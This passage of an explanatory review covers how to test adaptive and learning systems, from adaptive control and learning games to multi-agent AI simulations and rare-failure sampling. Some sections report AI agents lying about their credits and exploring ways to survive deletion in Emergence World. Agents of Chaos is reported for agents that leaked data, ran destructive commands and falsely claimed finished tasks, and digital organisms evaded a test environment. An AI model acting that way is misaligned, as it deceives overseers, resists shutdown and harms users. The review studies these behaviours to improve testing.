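During the first 13 minutes, a test of a frozen copy of the controller would show that it was stable, and each later copy would have a smaller measured error than the one before. The controller would also pass a ten-minute test with learning switched on. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance, so a disturbance of 0.3 would take about 22 hours to cause the same failure. In this example, the tester could have spotted the problem early by plotting the gain as well as the error.

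The example also shows how simulations can mislead the researchers who run them. The first version of the work, *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982), reported instability from a constant disturbance of three millionths. By the inverse-square rule, a disturbance that small would take about 25 million years to cause instability. In a report with the same title as the 1985 paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) used the much larger disturbances and thanked colleagues for finding errors in the earlier simulations, without saying what the errors were. In 1982 the team wrote that these algorithms could not be considered serious practical alternatives to other methods, but by 1985 they accepted them where a backup controller known to be stable could take over.

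### Replies and repairs

In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström gave a different explanation. A constant command provides information only about the steady output, but the controller is adjusting two gains, p and q. By the designer's equations, any pair with p = 0.5 − q gives the right steady output, so a disturbance can push the gains along this line and nothing corrects them. A large enough sine wave command at a low frequency would determine both gains. If the designer cannot choose the commands, Åström suggests checking whether they are informative enough, and adding small test signals or switching off adaptation when they are not.

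Rohrs and colleagues agree that informative commands help, but they point out that the sine wave that destabilised their controller is already informative by the usual measure. The commands also have to be dominated by low frequencies. Testing with varied manoeuvres can therefore make an adaptive controller look safer than it will be during weeks of steady running.

Without informative commands, even disturbances as small as the rounding errors in a computer simulation can set off bursts, in which the output departs far from the desired response but stays bounded (Mareels, 1986, *Dynamics of Adaptive Control*). According to Espana and Praly (1993), such intermittent behaviour can occur even while the adapted parameters hardly change, so plotting the gains won't always give a warning.

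The simplest fix is projection, which keeps the gains within a fixed range. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, proved that projection keeps every signal bounded for any command, for a class of omitted dynamics that includes Rohrs's. In the example above, a lower limit of −10 on q would stop the drift well before −17. However, the designer has to know a safe range beforehand, and a bounded error may still be large.

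General guarantees are harder to get. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) describes a general solution from 1988 that guarantees only negligible robustness, because its bounds worsen so quickly as uncertainty about the machine grows. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a broad class of nonlinear systems if the dynamics missing from the model stay below a threshold. How this threshold depends on the design of a neural network is still an open question. A larger network may leave less of the machine's behaviour unmodelled, but it may also lower the threshold. Choosing the network with the smallest prediction error could therefore reduce the safety margin.

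### Chaos from a single controller

Learning can also make a controller chaotic without making it fail. *Nonlinear dynamics in adaptive control* (Mareels and Bitmead, 1986) analyses a controller that works in discrete steps on a simple machine. A parameter b measures the dynamics that the controller's designer left out. The controller's gain settles into a repeating cycle when b is negative and behaves chaotically when b is positive. In both cases, the controller still stabilises the machine for a range of values of b.

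A small example behaves in the same way. The designer assumes that the next output is ay + u, where a is unknown, but the real machine also adds b times the previous output. The controller applies u = −ky. After each step, it resets k to the value that would have brought the output to zero if the designer's formula were right. Let z, z′ and z″ be three successive ratios of each output to the one before. A little algebra gives

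z″ = b/z′ − b/z

The unknown a no longer appears, as the designer intended. The machine is linear, so it cannot be chaotic by itself, but the learning rule makes the whole system nonlinear.

At b = −0.01, the ratio settles into alternating between 0.14 and −0.14, and the output dies away. At b = 0.01, two runs both begin with a ratio of 0.1, followed by 0.2 in the first run and 0.2001 in the second. Twelve steps later, the ratio is about 5.9 in the first run and −1.2 in the second. The controller still suppresses the output, which in the first run shrinks to less than a trillionth of its original size over those 14 ratios.

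Testing a frozen copy of this controller gives opposite results depending on when the gain is frozen. A copy with the gain reached after two steps shrinks the output to about a sixth of its size at each step, but a copy with the gain from twelve steps later multiplies the output by nearly six at each step. A tester who froze the later gain would therefore reject a controller that works. In Rohrs's example, a tester using a frozen copy would make the opposite mistake and approve a controller that is about to fail.

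### Several learners at once

*Chaos in Learning a Simple Two-Person Game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) studies two learners that play rock-paper-scissors against each other. Each gradually raises the probability of moves that have scored well against the other. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and a tie can have a nonzero payoff. The game is zero-sum if the two players' payoffs for a tie add up to zero.

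At equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time. In the zero-sum game, they never reach this equilibrium unless they start there, because the learning equations keep the product of all six probabilities (three for each player) constant, and that product has its highest value, 1/729, only at the equilibrium. If ties are worth nothing, the players' probabilities cycle regularly. If ties have a value, the learning can be regular or chaotic, depending on the players' starting probabilities. When the game isn't zero-sum, chaos can appear for a while and then die out.

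Over a long zero-sum match, each player still uses each move a third of the time on average, so a tester who looked only at the totals would wrongly conclude that both had settled on the equilibrium. Stopping one player from learning would also be misleading. Suppose the tester freezes it while it is playing rock half the time and each other move a quarter of the time. The other player then learns to play paper every time and gains an average of 0.25 points a round, if ties are worth nothing. In the real match, the first player would have adapted before this happened.

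Galla and Farmer (2013), in *Complex Dynamics in Learning Complicated Games*, asked how common such behaviour is. They generated random two-player games with many possible moves and used a learning rule called experience-weighted attraction. Each player keeps a score for every move. In each round, the player multiplies the old score by 1 − α and adds what the move would earn on average against the opponent's current mix of moves. The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(β × score). A player with a large α forgets quickly, and one with a large β strongly favours the moves with the best scores.

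The outcome depends mainly on the ratio α/β and on the correlation between the two players' payoffs, which is −1 in a zero-sum game and 1 if both players always receive the same payoff. When α/β is large, learning settles at a single point. When α/β is small, learning cycles or becomes chaotic if the payoffs are opposed. If they are aligned, it can settle at any of a huge number of points, depending on the starting conditions.

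Rock-paper-scissors with worthless ties shows how one setting can make the difference. If both players use this rule and start close to the even mix, each round multiplies their distance from it by about

√((1 − α)² + β²/3)

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, this factor is 0.95, so the players return to the even mix. With β = 1, it is 1.07, so they move away from it. At the even mix, the two versions play identically, so a frozen test there would give them the same score.

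In the chaotic cases, Galla and Farmer found that the players' total payoffs alternate between quiet periods and bursts of rapid change. A short learning test could fall entirely within a quiet period. Testing the aligned case requires many separate runs. These results come from simplified learning rules and random games, so they show that such behaviour is possible in a wide range of settings, but not how often it occurs in real products.

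### Systems that change the data they learn from

A system can create the same kind of feedback without any other learner, if its outputs change the data on which its developer later retrains it. For example, a traffic forecast changes which roads people take. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when repeated retraining settles down. They call a model stable if retraining it on the data that it produces itself leaves it unchanged. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

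ε < μ/L

- ε is the sensitivity of the data: how far their distribution can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters.
- μ is the least curvature of the training loss, which measures how firmly the data determine the best model.
- L limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change.

When the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εL/μ. Otherwise, retraining may still converge, but it isn't guaranteed to.

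Suppose a model predicts one number, θ, and people react to the prediction so that the average outcome becomes 1 + εθ. With squared error as the loss, μ and L are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. Retraining sets the prediction to the latest average:

θ′ = 1 + εθ

If ε = 0.5 and the first prediction is 0, the next predictions are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and they settle at 2. If ε = 1.2, they are 1, 2.2 and 3.64, and after ten rounds the prediction is about 26 and growing faster each round. This case also has a stable value, at −5, but every retraining moves the prediction further from it.

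A frozen test on the latest data cannot distinguish between these cases, because each new version predicts the average of that data exactly. The error appears only after release, when people react to the new prediction. With ε = 0.5, the first three versions are wrong by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. With ε = 1.2, they are wrong by 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73. In this example, a tester can recognise the dangerous case after two releases by checking whether the second error is larger than the first. A simulated test can reveal it before any release, but only if its model of how people react is about right.

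A system's stored records can also create feedback while its model stays fixed. In *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026) simulated an automated tutor with 10,000 artificial students over 100 steps, and repeated the simulation 50 times. The tutor keeps an estimate of each student's ability and chooses questions to match it. Students learn fastest when a question's difficulty matches their true ability. All students' starting abilities are drawn from the same distribution, but a fifth of the students represent people writing in non-standard English, and the grader marks 5% of their correct answers as wrong.

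These errors lower the tutor's estimates, so it sets easier questions, from which the students learn less. On a scale from 0 to 1, the affected students finished with an average ability of 0.884 and the others with 0.922, a gap of 0.038. The gap was wider in the tutor's estimates, which were 0.593 for the affected group and 0.682 for the others. Both estimates were too low because they lag behind students who are improving. When the grader wrongly rejected 15% of the affected students' correct answers, the gap in ability grew to 0.147.

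Kamalov and colleagues also derived a threshold error rate for a simplified version of the tutor. Below it, affected students get questions that are too easy but still learn, and above it, the questions are so easy that their ability declines. The paper is inconsistent about whether a 5% error rate is above or below this threshold. If the tutor aims for half the answers to be correct, the formula as stated in the paper gives a threshold of 5.7%, but using the slope from the simulation gives 4.0%, which may explain the inconsistency.

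The evidence for the 5% error rate is weak. The team gave three small language models 40 correct answers, each in standard English and in a second-language version. One model rejected two of the 40 second-language versions, and the other two rejected none. This difference is not statistically significant, and a tester who saw only the grader's results might reasonably have ignored it. Testing the tutor before its first lesson would not have revealed the problem either, because the two groups' abilities were still equal and the feedback had not begun.

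The team also tried having the tutor set a slightly harder question when a student stays well below the rest of the class for several steps. If the student passes, the tutor raises its estimate of the student to that level. This reduced the gap to 0.003. Kamalov and colleagues caution that the gap closed almost completely partly because the simulation is simple, since real students may become frustrated or give up.

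## Unexpected behaviour observed in simulated worlds

Kamalov and colleagues could work out on paper roughly when their tutor would start to harm its students, because it followed a few simple rules. This is rarely possible in richer simulated worlds, where researchers usually have to run a system to find out what it does. The results have surprised them for decades.

### Historical cases

Many of the early surprises came from evolutionary algorithms, which generate random variants of a program, keep those that score best and repeat. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects researchers' accounts of such surprises, including one from Robert Feldt, who evolved controllers for the cable that brakes a landing aircraft. The score rewarded low forces on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Evolution soon produced controllers with nearly perfect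 scores, even for heavy bombers. The score described the goal reasonably well, but the controllers exploited a fault in the simulator's arithmetic. They applied a force so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

In another account, Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time, so the ones that copy fastest take over. To block every mutation that sped up copying, his system measured each mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying speeds in the main population rose anyway. The surviving organisms responded to the test environment's particular inputs by not copying, a distant forerunner of evaluation awareness in language models. Ofria then gave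 the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Speeds levelled off for a while and then rose again, because some organisms now randomly varied whether they performed the tasks that sped up copying.

The first fault was that the test conditions differed from the real ones. The second was that Ofria's system tested each mutant only once. An organism that speeds up half the time would pass one test half the time, but would pass all of ten tests only once in 1,024 attempts. One that speeds up a tenth of the time would still pass all ten in about 35% of attempts.

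*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes two teams of simulated agents that learned hide-and-seek by playing against each other. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost one otherwise, and the seekers scored the reverse. The agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but earned no points for doing so. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could move.

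Later, the seekers began to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. They could do this because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't standing on the floor, and an agent gripping the box beneath it took the box along. The reward worked as intended, since the seekers did find the hiders, but no real body could move this way. The seekers didn't exploit the flaw for a very large number of games, because box riding was of little use until the hiders had learned to lock the ramps. When several systems learn together, a simulator can therefore pass a long trial and still contain a flaw that matters only against better opponents.

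In the fourth case, the simulator and the reward were both sound. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. The agent starts on the left and earns its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the far right during training. When the team put the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Running to the end had earned as much as seeking the coin in every training level, so testing on more levels like these could not have revealed the failure. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

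### Emergence World

Each of these failures had a cause the researchers could identify and remove. Causes are much harder to isolate when language models act freely in an open-ended world for weeks. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten language-model agents and the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four.

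The towns have more than 40 locations and follow New York's time and weather. Agents act by choosing from over 120 software tools, some of which work only in certain places. The models' parameters stay fixed, but the agents adapt because the platform stores their experiences, diary entries and relationships and feeds them into later prompts. Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. It can also receive credits from another agent or steal them. Agents can propose new rules at the town hall, and a proposal with 70% support can change the constitution or remove a resident. The starting rules prohibit theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding.

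In the table below, a crime is a completed punch, theft or act of arson. The crime counts come from Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate turnout, 55–85% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | 183 | Few proposals |
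| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | High turnout, close to 55% in favour |

The Gemini and Grok worlds both averaged about 46 crimes a day, but the Gemini world had a far higher total because the Grok world ended after about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes and died because they did not do enough to maintain their energy.

The Claude agents began passing laws on the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Akkil and colleagues regard approval above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping. The agents' prompt included an instruction not to vote for everything.

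The Claude world also had the most confirmed cases of deception. Akkil and colleagues had another language model flag possible lies among all 70,489 logged actions, then checked the flags against records of credits, votes and events. In 18 confirmed cases, a Claude agent told others that it had no credits left when it still had some. The mixed world had 12 confirmed cases, the Gemini world five and the Grok world four. The worlds lasted for different lengths of time, however, and the Claude and Grok worlds had similar daily rates, at 1.2 and 1.0. A lie told to five agents also counts as five cases.

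Only five of the classifier's 16 flags in the Gemini world proved correct when checked. The classifier had mistaken some truthful reports of theft and arson for fabrications. A test that relied on the classifier alone would have penalised agents for reporting crimes.

### What the set-up contributed

Akkil and colleagues gave the agents in Emergence World ready-made tools for punching, theft and arson to create moral dilemmas, whereas Feldt's controllers found a loophole that he had not known about. Every agent has a need called Influence, and the prompt lists punching among the ways to restore it, alongside a warning that physical violence is criminal. The arson tool is described as an extreme crime, for use only by a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The conflict mediator's instructions are to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontation.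 An agent that punched another may have been following these cues, or playing a part in what it recognised as a simulation.

Since all the worlds shared the same prompts, the cues alone cannot explain why the Gemini agents committed 683 crimes and the Claude agents none. But the cues could explain much of the Gemini total, and the models might rank differently under other prompts. The comparison shows only how each model responds to this environment, although Akkil and colleagues argue that a high count under identical rules reflects the model and not its environment. Rerunning the Gemini world with punching removed from the list of ways to gain Influence would show how much that cue matters.

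The crime count also leaves out failed attempts, and there can be many of them. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), the model Llama 3.1 attempted violations in 82% of cases under one kind of pressure, but succeeded in only 41%. Failed attempts are unlikely to change the Claude agents' clean record, because the classifier flagged attempts as well as completed crimes, and all 29 of its flags in the Claude world were for deception. However, technical errors left up to 200 actions unchecked.

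The exact numbers are uncertain because Akkil and colleagues report figures from one representative run per world, and some of their counts conflict. The paper lists 237 violations in the mixed world, while the announcement lists 352. The paper also attributes 28 arsons to an agent, Flora, in one place and 56 in another. Differences of this size matter little when comparing 683 with zero, but they rule out fine comparisons. The team released its prompts and logs, so others can recount. To save money, it used cheaper models instead of each developer's best, and it does not present the results as a ranking.

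The researchers also have a commercial interest because they work for Emergence AI, which Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, describes as an enterprise AI start-up. The company ends its announcement by arguing that autonomous systems need formally verified safety architectures, meaning software limits that are mathematically proved to hold. The experiment did not test this, because none of the five worlds had such limits on the criminal tools.

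### Agents in mixed company

The mixed world had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. For each model, Akkil and colleagues compared the share of actions that were violations in this world with the share in the world that had only that model's agents.

| Model | Alone | In mixed company |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
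| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

They call this normative drift and conclude that an agent's safety depends partly on the other agents around it. The fall in Grok's rate is the strongest evidence, but the rates being compared come from different sets of roles. In the all-Grok world, Grok also played the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, who were threatening and robbing each other on the first day. Gemini played both roles in the mixed world. A fairer comparison would match each Grok agent in the mixed world with the agent in the same role in the all-Grok world.

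Gemini's average is also misleading, because two of its three agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the mixed world's 237 violations, while the third committed only three. Crimes in the mixed world eventually levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues attribute to either saturation or growing restraint. The deaths of agents may be a simpler explanation, since Emergence AI reports that crimes levelled off at the time when seven of the ten agents died.

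One agent, Kade, committed all three of the Claude agents' violations. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the shared library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed world, so its violation rate was 0.07%. In the Claude world, it took 1,826 actions without a violation. By the rule of three, this is consistent with any rate up to about 0.16%, so the counts alone do not show that Kade changed. The order of events is better evidence of a change, because Kade broke the rules only after Flora's attacks.

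Even so, Kade may not have learned anything from its neighbours' norms. The same model might retaliate in any world where another agent had burned down its home, a situation that never arose in the Claude world. The change would then be a distribution shift, not an adaptation. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by restarting the mixed world from the tenth day with two versions of Kade, one with all its memories and one that knew only about the fires. If both retaliated equally often, the fires would be enough to explain the behaviour, but if only the version with all its memories retaliated, living among agents that broke the rules would have changed it.

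### Chaos or differences between models

Akkil and colleagues stress that identical starting conditions led to radically different outcomes. Replacing the model is a large change, since it affects how all ten agents choose every action, so the divergence is not in itself evidence of chaos, which concerns small differences. The worlds also differed from the first day, when the classifier flagged 51 actions in the Grok world, 14 in the Gemini world and none in the Claude world.

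Only repeated runs with the same model could provide evidence of chaos. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and found that the numbers varied but the general outcome did not. This suggests that the model largely determines how a world ends. The evidence is weak, because even if three out of three runs end the same way, up to 63% of runs could still end differently, at 95% confidence.

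Individual events could still be chaotic even if the overall outcome is predictable, as with the long-run averages of the logistic map. Variation between runs is not enough to tell whether they are, because language models choose words partly at random, so two runs would differ even in a stable world. A tester could copy a world's complete state on the third day, change one memory in one copy, and continue running both with the live news and weather switched off. Pairs of unaltered copies would show how much difference the random word choices make alone. By comparing many pairs of both kinds, the tester could see whether the differences caused by the changed memory keep growing or disappear.

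The team also claims that small differences on the first day grew into large ones by the second week, and that outcomes cluster at a few distinct types instead of spreading along a scale. Five outcomes are too few to establish a cluster, especially as the team assigned the types from a list of five and gave each world a different one. They also classed the GPT-5-mini world as "dysfunction without governance", although their definition of that type requires an intact population and all ten of that world's agents died.

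In Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, Adrian Kosowski, chief scientific officer of Pathway AI, warns against drawing too much from single runs. He argues that such tests become science only when researchers can reproduce, disturb and explain the sudden changes they observe. Belinda Chiera, of Adelaide University, sees the platform as a way to explore what could happen rather than as a forecast.

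Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, studied a sudden change of this kind under much tighter control. They gave language-model agents puzzles about moving objects between rooms and containers, in a simulator that records the true position of everything after each step. They varied the number of items an agent had to track and the number of conditions linking them, and ran each combination 100 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with five items and always failed with 20 or more. In a finer search, its limit was about 14 items, compared with 19 for GPT-4o-mini and 10 for Llama-3 70B.

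The agents also kept a written record of where everything was, which Song and Cai could compare with the actual positions. In 78% of Claude Haiku's failed puzzle runs near the limit, this record became unreliable before the agent made its first invalid move, and the median lead across all the failed runs was two steps. Testers can therefore watch the record for signs of trouble before performance fails, as they can watch the drifting gain in Rohrs's controller. The collapse was sudden partly because Song and Cai chose this puzzle for their main experiments after pilot runs had shown a steep drop. The same pattern appeared in two other simulators, one for navigation and one for sequences of software tools. In all three, however, the collapse came from making the task harder, so it is not evidence of chaos.

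### Shocks and volatility

On 15 September 2026, Emergence AI released the results of a second experiment, this time with deliberate shocks. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that the company ran seven identical worlds for 16 days and introduced events such as phishing attacks and misinformation. Some agents accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When agents believed that humans might end the experiment, they explored ways to survive deletion. One of the shocks was a false claim that human lawmakers were about to shut down the agents' world, according to the Bulgarian news report *Нова притеснителна симулация*.

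According to the same report, agents running GPT-5.5 dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while those running Gemini 3.5 Flash became wordy and used a lot of jargon. The company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, saw clear evidence that agents were trying to be less transparent, but admitted that his team did not know why they communicated this way. Unusual language is not by itself evidence of concealment, because agents that talk mostly to each other for two weeks could develop shorthand without needing to hide anything. A tester would have to show that the agents wrote differently when they expected humans to read the messages.

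The team would need matching worlds without shocks to attribute any of this behaviour to the shocks, and neither report mentions such worlds. The first experiment can't serve as the comparison because it used older models. However, the Grok world collapsed around the fourth day in both experiments, which suggests that the shocks mattered less than the choice of model. In the second experiment, the Grok agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate.

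A controlled study of volatility would keep the model, task and tools the same, change only how often or how sharply conditions shift, and record harmful actions as well as success. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to do all of this for language-model agents, although several come close. *EconEvals* (2025) tests purchasing and scheduling under fixed conditions and price-setting under changing ones, so a difference in scores could come from the task rather than the volatility. Song and Cai include the frequency of changes among the factors they tested, but give no figures for it.

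Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, built a game in which an agent must collect three keys and leave through a door. The agent sees only the squares around it, sometimes incorrectly. Every 25 steps, a change in the "weather" can alter how reliably it moves and how much energy it uses. Every 50 steps the game moves it to another square, and every 100 steps its abilities change. With all these disturbances active, GPT-5.2 won 48% of its games on the smallest grid and 26% on the largest, and Gemini 3 Pro won 50% and 38%.

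Longer games contain more changes, but larger grids are also harder to cross, so this decline does not measure the effect of volatility. Many of the wins also came before the slower changes could take effect. On the smallest grid, the four strongest models averaged between 23 and 43 steps per win, so they often finished before the first forced move. Even on the largest grid, their averages stayed below 100 steps, when the agent's own abilities change.

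Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also switched off every disturbance except one and varied its strength, which is the right design for isolating volatility. But they played only five games at each setting, so an agent that won all five could still have a failure rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. They measured success and efficiency, but not whether volatility makes agents more likely to do harm.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) uses pairs of command-line tasks with the same objective. In the second task of each pair, something the agent relied on in the first no longer holds, but the task is still solvable. This isolates one change more cleanly than Emergence World 2 does, and it shows whether an agent can revise a strategy that used to work. However, it tests only recovery from a single change, so it does not show how an agent behaves in an environment that keeps changing. Testers could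 extend the method to harmful behaviour fairly easily by giving the agent an easy but prohibited way to finish each task, then comparing how often it takes that route with and without the change.

### Live tools and human adversaries

A simulated world contains only the tricks and pressures that its designers or agents introduce. In *Agents of Chaos* ("chaos" in the everyday sense), Shapira and colleagues (2026) instead gave six agents real email accounts, file storage and unrestricted command-line access, and connected them to a live chat server. Over two weeks, 20 researchers made ordinary requests or tried to cause failures.

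The researchers got agents to obey people who did not own them, disclose sensitive information and run destructive commands on the computers they were using. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. The damage came through email and file access, which a useful assistant needs, and the agents had no tools labelled as criminal. The team also recorded six cases of safe behaviour and some attacks that failed.

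In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed they had not. A tester who relied on these reports would have counted the failures as successes. Akkil and colleagues avoided a similar mistake in Emergence World by checking claims about credits against the ledger. Any test with live tools needs a record that is equally independent of the agents.

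People adapt their attacks to what an agent has just done, so they can find weaknesses that a fixed script would miss. For the same reason, nobody can repeat their conversations exactly with a second model. The 11 case studies in *Agents of Chaos* show that these failures can happen with real tools, but not how often.

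## Searching a simulator for rare failures

*Agents of Chaos* set out to find failures, which is a separate aim from estimating how often they occur. An engineer who wants to fix a drone can learn a lot from a single replayable crash, but someone deciding whether the drone may fly over a town needs to know the crash rate.

When failures are rare, random sampling is slow both at finding them and at estimating their probability. Suppose the true failure probability P is one in a million. A tester who draws runs at random needs a million runs, on average, to find the first failure. Estimating P takes much longer. In n runs the tester expects nP failures, and the count typically varies by about √(nP), so the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(nP). An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or 100 million runs.

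### Importance sampling

A tester can avoid most of these runs by making failures more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of run x under normal conditions, and let c(x) be 1 if that run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The tester draws runs from a different distribution, q(x), and multiplies each result by a weight:

w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

The expected value of a weighted result is then

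Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × c(x) = Σ p(x) c(x) = P

The altered distribution cancels out, so the estimate is correct on average for any q that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing. The choice of q affects only how much the estimate varies between tests, though this effect can be very large.

Suppose a drone meets six gusts on each flight and crashes only if all six push it towards a wall. Each gust does so with probability 0.1, independently of the others, so P is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The tester changes the simulated wind so that each gust pushes towards the wall with probability 0.9. About 53% of flights (0.9⁶) now crash, and each crash has a weight of (0.1/0.9)⁶, or 1/531,441. Multiplying the new crash rate by this weight gives one in a million again. Because about half of the flights now crash, the tester needs 88 flights for a relative error of 10%, instead of 100 million.

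This reduction in flights depends on knowing how the drone crashes. Suppose the drone also adapts in flight, and its learned correction can drift in calm air, as the gain in Rohrs's controller did under a steady disturbance. Suppose this drift causes a crash in one in 100,000 of the flights in which no gust pushes towards the wall. About 53% of real flights are this calm, so the drift adds 5.3 crashes per million flights and raises the true rate from 1 to 6.3 per million. In the altered wind, only one flight in a million is this calm. The tester's 88 flights will almost certainly include none, so the tester will still report one crash per million, give or take 10%.

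The estimate is still correct on average, but only because a calm crash would turn up once in 100 billion flights, with a weight of 531,441. The tester can get some warning by averaging the weights of all the flights, including those that did not crash. The average should be 1, by the same cancellation as before, but in a test of 88 flights it would usually be less than 0.05. Such a low average shows that the test has barely sampled the conditions in which the drone normally flies. It does not show whether the drone crashes in those conditions. If the tester draws half of the flights from the ordinary wind, no weight can exceed 2, but the first calm crash would still take about 376,000 flights on average.

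### Learning from weaker versions

Testers rarely know in advance which conditions cause failures, so they may try to learn this from data. But a system that rarely fails produces very little data about failing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind addressed this by using failures from earlier in training. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to stand without falling. The finished robot fell only once in about 110,000 runs, but its earlier versions had fallen much more often. The team used the records from training to train a second network, which predicts the chance of a fall from the robot's starting posture and the stage of training.

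To find a failure, the tester draws many starting postures at random, runs the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall, and repeats until the robot falls. To estimate the failure rate, the tester uses the same predictions to choose q, the distribution that starts are drawn from. The best q samples each start in proportion to its ordinary probability times the square root of its chance of failure. The square root appears because the tester controls only the start, and chance affects the rest of the run. A start that fails once in 100 runs is therefore sampled a tenth as often as an equally probable start that always fails, rather than a hundredth as often.

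The team also tested a driving program on simulated tracks, counting any collision with a wall as a failure. In the table, the figures for finding a failure are medians over five trained agents. The figures for estimating the failure rate are the number of runs needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

| Task | Random sampling | With the predictor | Reported saving |
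|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fall (humanoid) | 110,000 runs | 33 runs | 3,100 times |
| Find a collision (driving) | 1,000 runs | 5 runs | 198 times |
| Estimate the fall rate (humanoid) | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs | 34 times |
| Estimate the collision rate (driving) | 11,000 runs | 750 runs | 14 times |

The predictor reduces testing much less when the goal is to estimate a failure rate, because the estimate has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportions, while a search can stop at the first failure. Even so, a 34-fold reduction can change which version a developer releases. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid. In random testing, 36 of them never fell, so there was no way to rank those 36. Using the predictor, they chose a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

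A simpler method is to rerun the situations that caused failures during training. This often beats random sampling, but the final agent may have learned to handle those situations and still fail in others. For one of the humanoids, the reruns found no failures, although random testing found some.

The predictor has a similar weakness, because it relies on the final agent failing in situations like those where earlier agents failed. If it rates a dangerous start as safe, the tester will usually underestimate the risk, as with the calm flights above. Uesato and colleagues argue that a predictor trained on weaker agents tends instead to rate safe starts as dangerous. They also suggest running random tests alongside, which at most doubles the amount of testing. However, their agents had finished learning, and a system that keeps learning after release can develop new kinds of failure. For example,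 a predictor trained on the early, stable versions of Rohrs's controller would have had no failures to learn from.

In road traffic, danger depends on what the other drivers do throughout the run, not only on how it starts. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, published in *Nature*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated cars around the tested one to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments and to drive normally otherwise. Nearly all moments in traffic are harmless and contribute nothing to this training, so the team removed them from the training data and joined up the critical moments that remained. They then weighted the results to correct the crash rate for the extra danger. The team also drove a real automated car on test tracks while feeding it simulated traffic. The method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than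 ordinary testing. However, it estimates the crash rate in the team's model of human driving, so any error in that model carries over into the estimate.

Collisions are rare, so a learning program still has few informative moments to learn from. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) proposes risk fields, which give the program guidance about danger throughout a drive, even when there is no collision.

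### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs only a measure of how close a run has come to failure, so the tester doesn't have to predict which conditions cause it. Suppose a drone flies beside a wall, and the tester marks six decreasing distances from the wall, the last being contact. If a flight has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the first distance, and the same chance of reaching each later distance once it has reached the one before, the chance of a crash is again one in a million.

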